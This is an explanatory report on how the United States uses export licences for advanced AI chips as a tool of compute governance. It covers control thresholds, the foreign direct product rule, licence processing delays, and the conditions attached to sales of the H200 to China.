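# Chip licensing as compute governance: licence conditions, whitelists and customer vetting

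## What is a chip licence, and why can one government control so much computing power with it?

A chip licence is a government's permission to send advanced computer chips to a particular buyer abroad. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which companies install by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). China, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and others have their own approval systems, but US rules apply to most advanced AI chips, including those made in Asia.

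ECRA gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. A server can therefore need permission when it leaves Texas for Singapore, again when it goes on to Malaysia, and a third time when a new owner in Kuala Lumpur buys it. The statute also lets BIS issue rules without the usual advance notice and comment period. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased some sales to China, took effect the day it was published. That freedom partly explains why the rules have changed so often since 2022.

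### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone can copy a program or a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip has to be made and shipped. A large AI data centre needs thousands of chips and enough power to run them. Nvidia (2023), the American market leader, rates each of its H200 GPUs at up to 700 watts.

Few companies design such chips, and fewer make them. Nvidia and its American rival AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies, and for the most advanced chips the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese designers have also used foreign foundries. In 2023, BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use American design software. Observers thought the aim was to keep those firms' advanced designs out of Taiwanese foundries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*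 (2025). Foundries also buy some of their essential machines from American suppliers. A government with power over the supply of design software and machines can set terms for nearly every later step in the supply chain.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

BIS claims authority over a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which makes some foreign goods subject to US export law because of how they were made. The version for AI chips is in paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024).

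1. The item must be a controlled AI chip, a computer that contains one, or certain related technology.
2. It must have a link to US technology, and either of two links will do. The item may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US rules. Or it may come from a plant where the whole plant, or any "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts, so one indispensable machine is enough.
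3. The item must be going somewhere the rule covers. Until January 2025 that meant certain countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS then made the scope worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule of November 2026 kept it so.

An item that passes these tests is "subject to the EAR". Whether shipping it requires a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will get it.

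BIS created an earlier rule of this kind in 2020 to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. A case from June 2026 gives an idea of how far such rules reach. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch had made sensors and automotive software in Germany that went to Huawei or its affiliates. The goods needed US licences because the subsidiaries' plants relied on equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Bosch paid about $36 million, and BIS blamed a compliance team too small to cope with the new rule, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) recounts.

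The United States claims legal authority over more chipmaking than it can control in practice. TSMC has strong reasons to obey, since it needs American machines and sells to American customers. A Chinese factory that the United States has already cut off has much less to lose. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US rules, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Such a warning can deter buyers outside China but has little effect on Huawei itself.

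### Which chips count: 3A090 and 4A090

BIS gives every controlled item a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. A set of paragraphs ending in ".z" covers other products that contain such a chip, so that nobody can avoid the rule by building the chip into a different kind of machine. The 3A090 thresholds set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) are based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power.

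| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Paragraphs 3A090.a and .b do not cover chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is under 4,800.

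The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what an AI model does when it runs. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the maker's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication.

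Nvidia lists the H200's speed on 8-bit numbers as 3,958 trillion operations per second "With sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Sparsity doubles the listed speed, but BIS does not count it. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion with sparsity and 989.5 trillion without, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288, but BIS uses the highest result. The H200's TPP is therefore more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and a thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

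Anyone who missed the footnote would calculate 31,664, well over the ceiling of 21,000 under which BIS has been willing to consider sales to China since January 2026.

TPP is also a rather narrow measure, because it doesn't account for memory. The H200 and the older H100 have the same 8-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, and so the same TPP, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory to the H200's 141, and its memory is slower. Nvidia advertises the H200 as up to twice as fast as the H100 at running large language models. This is presumably why BIS included a separate limit on memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule.

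Nvidia has designed around the thresholds more than once. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, also used the speed of a chip's links to other chips as a test, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and adding performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The new measure was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which had fast memory but fewer cores. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, so a chip designed to stay under the published thresholds can still need a licence.

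### Requirement, review policy, exception, blacklist

The law has four separate mechanisms for controlling chips, and a change in one can leave the others unchanged. News reports often leave out this distinction and describe chips as "banned" or "allowed".

Whether an exporter needs a licence for AI chips depends largely on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which for these rules includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The D:5 countries and Macau make up the restricted countries. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise national-security or missile concerns, while A:5 and A:6 hold partners. The October 2023 rule required licences for all three D groups, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6, so it covered Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan as well as China. In November 2026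 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for certain US-owned buyers.

The review policy determines whether officials presume approval of a licence application, judge it case by case, or presume denial. This policy can change while the licence requirement stays in place, as happened with Cambodia. The State Department took the country off its arms-embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed it from Group D:5 the following February. Cambodia stayed in Group D:1, so a shipment there still needs a licence, but the presumption of denial that goes with D:5 no longer applies to the country as a destination.

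The H200 is the more consequential example. In January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell it to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, and none gained a right to ship. BIS nonetheless expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the deal meets set conditions. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, dates from January 2025 and is still in force. It covers chips shipped to private companies that will develop, produce or store them. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it is open only to buyers that are outside the restricted countries and whose parent companies are also outside them.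 The exporter must decide whether the exception applies and is responsible for any mistake.

The blacklist, which BIS calls the Entity List, names specific parties. Exports to a listed party need a licence, which BIS usually refuses, and the requirement covers many goods far more ordinary than AI chips. A Chinese company that appears on no list still needs a licence for an H200 because it is in China. A list of names is also easy to get around. The Congressional Research Service records that Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers.

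### Why headquarters can matter as much as location

Licensing rules based only on destination would let a Chinese company buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where no licence is needed. To close this gap, BIS introduced a rule in November 2023 requiring a licence for advanced chips meant for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, wherever the company itself is located.

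A seller needs no licence to supply H200s to a Japanese firm in Osaka for the firm's own use. If the buyer is a Japanese company that belongs to a group in Shanghai, the seller needs a licence, and officials start from a presumption of denial. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to buyers located in China and Macau but kept the presumption of denial for their subsidiaries elsewhere. Oddly, the parent in Shanghai now has a better chance of a licence for an H200 than its subsidiary in Osaka.

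For about a year, exporters had some reason to doubt that the headquarters rule still applied. In January 2025 BIS folded it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and the headquarters rule might have lapsed with it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, decided that this announcement counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the decision mostly added to the confusion.

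BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never suspended the headquarters rule, because the headquarters rule was older. Exporters had to keep applying for licences. Until further notice, BIS let "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term it did not define, keep using and servicing chips they already had if they otherwise complied with the regulations.

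In practice a seller now has to know who ultimately owns its customer, which is harder to establish than a delivery address. BIS has since read the rule even more broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company even when that company is only the main remote user of the data centre where the chip is located.

### Main dates

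- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, aimed at China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites 3A090, extends the licence requirement to more countries and adds the headquarters rule.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
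- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- July 2026: BIS gives the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and extends licensing to data centres that supply Chinese companies remotely.

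## How is an application decided, and how long does it take?

Suppose a server maker in Texas wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. Since November 2026 that sale has needed a licence. The company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and describes the chips, their intended use and the parties to the deal. BIS then registers the application by entering it in its processing system. The legal deadlines run from registration, and BIS can return a defective form without registering it.

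After that, each step has its own time limit under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations that deals with applications.

### From registration to decision

BIS has nine days for its initial review of an application. Its licensing officers check that the exporter has used the right control code, ask for missing documents, and return the application if the sale needs no licence. They can also approve the application or move to deny it. Otherwise they refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

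The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body whose chair makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can make that appeal. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, and then to the president.

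| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Decision by the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Decision by the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

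The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the president. This allows time for a dispute that reaches the president. An application that no department contests should be finished by about day 39.

Some events stop the clock on an application. The most important for AI chips is probably negotiation with the applicant, while BIS waits for answers to its questions or for the exporter to accept proposed conditions. The clock also stops while BIS consults a foreign government under certain agreements or seeks its assurances about how the buyer will use the goods, and during a pre-licence check, in which US officials confirm that the buyer exists and is reliable. Such checks can explain very few delays, since BIS completed only 54 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A policy review by BIS's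 own leadership is not among the events that stop the clock.

BIS can also return an application without action, usually because the exporter has not supplied enough information. If the exporter files again, the count of days restarts from zero. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that returned applications also complicate the approval statistics. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of applications, denied 2% and presumably returned the other 13% or so. Excluding the returned applications, the approval rate rises to 98%.

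If BIS misses the 90-day limit, the application stays pending. Unlike another department's silence, BIS's does not count as consent.

The review is also clumsier than the regulations suggest. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a process split between several computer systems. BIS works on applications in an unclassified system, and the other departments reply in a classified one. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information there. Some of BIS's time on disputes therefore goes to cases where nobody had yet decided to object. BIS also acknowledged removing conditions from five licences after the Operating Committee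 had agreed to them, because it considered the conditions redundant or irrelevant.

### What the figures measure

BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. By its own count the average was 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Exporters describe much longer waits, and three sets of their figures are in circulation:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade body, collected processing times from its members. They appear in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026.
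- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026 for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.
- The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, ran a quick survey in July 2026. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, presents the results.

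| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Applications processed in 2025, about 30,500 | Average of 62 days |
| SIA members, in Transport Topics | Licences for chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | Each firm's own average | Over 180 days at 56% of firms, over 300 at 33% |
| Zheng | Firms with applications still pending | 66% had waited at least three months, 31% one to two years |

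All four can be true, because BIS's average covers everything from firearms to supercomputers and mixes quick cases with slow ones. In fiscal 2002, BIS needed 11 days for applications it decided alone and 44 for those it referred to other departments. Twenty years later, applications involving China took about 77 days, compared with 40 for all cases, according to testimony by BIS's then head reported in the South China Morning Post.

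A small group of very slow cases barely moves such an average. If 95% of the applications in 2025 took 45 days and 5% took 385 days, the average would be

0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 385 = 62 days

which is BIS's figure, even though some 1,500 applications would have waited more than a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how little an average of 62 days rules out.

The average excludes applications that BIS has not decided, so an application filed in February 2025 and still open in December did not affect the 2025 figure. BIS could therefore lower its average by deciding the easy cases and leaving the hard ones open. There is no evidence that it does so on purpose, but a hold on Chinese cases would have that effect.

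BIS has not published the size of the backlog. Two of Bloomberg's sources said BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025, and another said new applications fell by 15%. If BIS had kept pace with new applications in 2024, a rough estimate from those figures is that it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it processed. A 43-day government shutdown late in the year accounts for part of the shortfall. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked BIS for the actual numbers of applications received and processed.

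CSIS sent its survey through SIA and two other trade associations, asked for one reply per company, and got 31 usable answers, nearly all from large firms and about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry. Firms with bad experiences may have been keener to reply, as CSIS acknowledges. The percentages and a breakdown by market suggest that 27 firms answered the question about review times, so 56% would be 15 firms. Each company also counts equally, so one with three applications for China has the same weight as one with 300 for Germany. The survey is decent evidence that long waits are common among big chip exporters, but it doesn't show how long a typical application takes.

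The Council's survey had 31 respondents, from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, and the Council lobbies for easier trade with China. Some of the survey's percentages are based on fewer answers. The 95% of companies that named long reviews as a problem appear to be 20 firms out of 21. A firm needs only one old application to be counted among the 31% waiting one to two years. Still, the Council asked about pending cases, which BIS's average leaves out.

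SIA's figure of 76 days for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom may cover only an unusual set of sales. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips for those countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. None of the four sources gives a processing time for AI chips alone.

BIS responds to its critics that its 62-day average is "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark" and about the same as in 2024, despite the shutdown. But the legal limit applies to every application, so an average below 90 days doesn't show that BIS complies with it. The comparison is also generous to BIS, because an uncontested case should take about 39 days. Pauses in the statutory clock may explain some of the gap between 39 and 62 days, but BIS does not make clear whether its average includes them.

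BIS has a better point about timing. By its own figures, nearly all of the slowdown since 2023 had happened by the end of 2024, before the present leadership arrived. A BIS official had admitted to delays in chip licensing as early as January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024).

### Why applications wait

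BIS has been short of licensing staff for years. GAO found that Export Administration, the unit that handles applications and drafts rules, had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The number of applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, from 24,782 to 37,943. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used the plan after that, because the employees who worked on it had left. Commerce agreed with GAO that BIS should write a new one, but said in December 2025 that it would not respond further. GAO still lists that recommendation and three others as open.

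Export Administration then lost many of its experienced staff. Bloomberg reported that nearly a fifth of its employees had left by April 2026 and that ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands. The departures included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, according to some sources, at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the agency described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs.

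Most of the new money is going to enforcement. In testimony to Congress, Jeffrey Kessler, who has run BIS since March 2025, asked for 370 more enforcement posts and 38 more in Export Administration (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He wants those 38 people for technical work in support of enforcement, so they may do little to shorten the queue of licence applications.

Staff numbers can't be the whole explanation. Export Law Blog reported at the time that BIS cut its average processing time from 31 days to 23 between 2010 and 2014, while yearly applications rose from about 22,000 to 31,000. BIS therefore handled about as many applications in 2014 as in 2025 but took little more than a third of the time. The mix of applications was different in 2014, when military aircraft and related goods were the largest category, and some of today's cases are surely harder.

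Kessler has also added a step that isn't in the regulations, which have the under secretary decide appeals but give the position no defined role in ordinary applications. Earlier under secretaries rarely intervened in individual cases, but several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR story, cites a current employee and two former ones who say that he personally screens all applications for fear of a wrong decision. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so spending two minutes on each would take over three hours. The person familiar with BIS's operations accepted that the administration has taken more control but denied that this caused a backlog.

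BIS has at times paused licence reviews. It began pausing many of them around 5 February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). SIA told its members there was no formal hold, but that licensing officers, mindful of the legal deadlines, had put certain applications in a "hold" status. Exporters could get nothing in writing. One law firm heard that "urgent" cases might still get through.

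BIS lifted and reimposed the pause several times that spring. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reports that in June an official told an industry advisory committee that licences were moving, if a little slowly, and a committee member replied that they had not seen one since January. Sources told Reuters that by August thousands of applications were stalled, although some exports, especially to allies, were still getting approval, in a story reprinted in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

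Policy and delay are hardest to separate in applications to export to China. Several firms in the CSIS survey reported that these applications seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leadership. Kate Koren, a co-author of the survey who left BIS in January 2026, blames mixed signals since President Trump met President Xi in October 2025. She told NPR that the administration wants both to protect American technology and to sell more of it, and that BIS's leaders are unsure which aim to follow. Her explanation fits the later complaints about China, but not the backlog of the previous summer, which predated the meeting.

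Firms that listed China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the rest. The second group had only seven firms, but its median was still well past the legal limit, so neither the difficulty of Chinese cases nor a hold on them can fully explain the delays.

The stage at which applications stall helps show the cause. If BIS merely lacked staff, files would pile up at the beginning, and some firms did report long waits before BIS assigned an officer. But hiring more officers would not help much with files that officers have already finished and that are waiting for a decision. Most likely, policy holds and sign-off at the top cause the longest delays for China, while the loss of staff matters more elsewhere. Much of this evidence deserves some caution because it comes from anonymous officials and from companies that want faster approvals. Warren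 also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy still meet regularly. If they don't, applications on which the departments disagree cannot be resolved.

### The queue as an undeclared restriction

A long enough wait amounts to a refusal for the exporter, but it is much less work for the government than a formal denial. When BIS decides to deny an application, it must write to the exporter within five days, citing the legal basis, explaining its specific concerns as far as security allows, and naming any changes that might alter the outcome. The exporter then has 20 days to respond and can appeal once the denial is final. BIS has none of these obligations while an application is pending, and the exporter has no denial to appeal.

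Officials can also hold applications without publishing a rule, and can end the hold whenever they like, for instance as part of a trade deal. Applications can keep waiting even after officials say they will be approved, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences to sell the H20 in China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales would go ahead. At the end of the month BIS had still issued no licences, and billions of dollars of orders were waiting.

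BIS presents its slower approvals as the end of "rubber-stamping". It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, compared with only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. A government is entitled to be stricter, but it can do that by issuing denials, which would give exporters a clear answer and let them look for other customers.

Delay also discourages companies from applying. Several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales because the timing had become too unpredictable, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid certain control codes. The queue may therefore have caused some of the 15% fall in applications in 2025, even though that fall makes the workload look lighter.

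Delays most obviously benefit foreign competitors. In the Council's survey, 73% of firms reported losing sales to Chinese rivals because of delays, and 55% to rivals from other countries. Most firms said comparable products were available from suppliers outside the United States. That is doubtful for the most powerful AI chips, which neither survey separates from other goods.

Companies with good connections gain too. When chip companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to get a licence approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. A small exporter can't easily do either. Timura and Toussaint (2026), trade lawyers at Gibson Dunn, suggest in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that exporters may win licences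 they couldn't get before by linking their sales to the administration's priorities, such as persuading other countries to adopt American AI technology. This is sensible advice for a client whose application depends on one office's discretion.

The queue of licence applications holds back exports, but Reuters found that people who want tighter controls on China were as alarmed as the exporters, because the same paralysis had also delayed new restrictions.

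The queue will probably grow, because BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for more sales. Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to *New AI Export Controls* (2026) by the law firm Dechert, which also warns lenders that approval times could affect their loans. Counted from 19 November, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. An operator that applied on the first day and waited BIS's average of 62 days would have its licence on 20 January. If it waited 210 days, like the median China exporter in the CSIS survey, it would get an answer in mid-June.

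## What can a government demand in return for a licence?

BIS often approves an application only on terms that bind the exporter, the buyer or both. It writes some of these terms into individual licences, which are normally confidential, and publishes others in its regulations. The most detailed public terms for AI chips are probably those in the rule of 15 January 2026, which opened case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. BIS later approved more than 879,000 chips for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

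To avoid a presumption that its licence application will be denied, an exporter must submit nine certifications or promise to supply any missing ones before shipping. BIS may check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate.

The rule covers only exports from the United States. Officials still apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for shipping H200s directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, so Nvidia has to bring its chips into the United States first, where the government can tax them.

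### The performance ceilings

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory, and it often limits how fast a model can produce answers. BIS says the H200 and AMD's MI325X pass. The makers' published specifications show how close both chips come to the ceilings, and why the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, fails.

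| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900 (1,307 × 16). That is less than 1% below the ceiling, so BIS presumably chose the ceiling with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 × 8). To get under both limits, Nvidia would have to cut the B200's computing power by more than 40% and its memory bandwidth by nearly a fifth.

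A cut-down Blackwell would face another obstacle if it were not sold in the United States. In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the new policy to chips that were on sale there on the day of publication. The binding text does not repeat that limit, but the first certification requires the exporter to state how many units it has shipped to American customers, and the volume cap depends on that number. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, so even a weak chip designed only for China would not qualify, although the H200 does.

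The first certification also covers the chip's specifications, including memory capacity, peak power use and the speed of its links to other chips. The exporter must explain any change to these since the chip model's launch.

### American customers first

In the second certification, the exporter promises that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times. It must also show that Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

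This promise is hard to keep when chips are scarce. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the time the rule came out, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. Filling those orders would have taken a lot of new production. The lawyer Vivian Dong points out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing processes as Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors it was experiencing "certain supply constraints". Whether making H200s for China would worsen those constraints depends on which parts are short, and only Nvidia and its suppliers know that in any detail.

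Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises exporters to keep production forecasts and reports on capacity use as evidence. These records would help BIS spot a careless claim, but nobody can directly observe what a foundry would have made without the Chinese orders.

### The 50% cap

The third certification limits export volume. BIS explains in the rule's preamble that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. The regulation itself applies the cap to aggregate TPP.

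Suppose a company has sold one million H200s in the United States. Their aggregate TPP is 15.8 billion, and half of that is 7.9 billion. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so this half equals 500,000 chips. Counting chips gives the same answer, because every H200 has the same TPP.

The two measures give different results only if an exporter may pool different models. A million B200s sold in the United States would have a combined TPP of 36 billion. Half of that would cover about 1.14 million H200s, more than twice the allowance in the first example. The regulation compares exports with American sales of "the same advanced computing commodities", which seems to rule out pooling. But *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, leaves out the word "same", and Morgan Lewis tells clients they may measure the cap in units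 or in performance.

The cap could apply to each licence separately or to all of them together. The law firm Covington (2026) describes it as a limit on chips exported "under the license". If BIS measured each licence separately, ten licences could together allow five times as many chips as the company had sold at home. The regulation refers to the aggregate exported to China or Macau, so a single total is the more natural reading, and only a single total would limit exports much.

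The cap is based on total American sales of the chip from its first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so the allowance never shrinks, even when American customers have moved on to newer models. The cap is loosest for a chip near the end of its commercial life, which may be what BIS intended.

Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule's cap of half the American total would still allow about two million H200-class chips into China. He compared that with all the computing power a typical leading American AI company owned in January 2026. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, saw the cap as a compromise that might be hard to enforce.

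### What the buyer has to promise

Apart from testing, the remaining conditions concern the buyer and its customers. The fourth certification excludes military and military-intelligence users and any use in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on the Entity List and certain parties under US sanctions may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.

These exclusions do not automatically cover companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, because the certification does not cite that list. Officials can still weigh a buyer's place on it when they review the application. The House committee pointed out that BIS had approved chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on the list.

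For the fifth certification, the exporter obtains a description of the buyer's procedures for vetting its own customers and passes it to BIS. The eighth requires a description of the buyer's physical security. BIS refers to "rigorous" vetting in its preamble, but the binding text sets no minimum standard for vetting or physical security, so officials have to judge each description for themselves.

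Nvidia resisted the know-your-customer terms in its licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied in February 2026 that the company had to accept them, according to a Reuters report summarised by Tahir (2026) in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*.

The sixth certification is a list of the customers who will rent the chips remotely, if they or their parent companies are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a cloud company in Shanghai, that would be nearly all its customers. The rule does not require the list to be updated when a new customer signs up, although an individual licence might. Morgan Lewis sees the demand as a break with BIS's old position that giving someone remote access to a chip is not in itself an export. BIS worked around that position by making control of remote users a condition for receiving the hardware.

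The seventh certification also covers what customers make with the chips. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give prohibited parties, such as companies on the Entity List, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

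Many Chinese developers publish their model weights. Read literally, the seventh certification forbids this for a model trained on licensed chips at a company that rents out computing power. A developer that bought the chips itself and rented none of them out could publish freely, because the condition applies only to buyers and users that provide such services. There is no obvious security reason for this difference.

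### Testing by an American laboratory

Under the ninth certification, an independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It must not be controlled by any company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have any financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The exporter files the laboratory's certificate with BIS before shipping.

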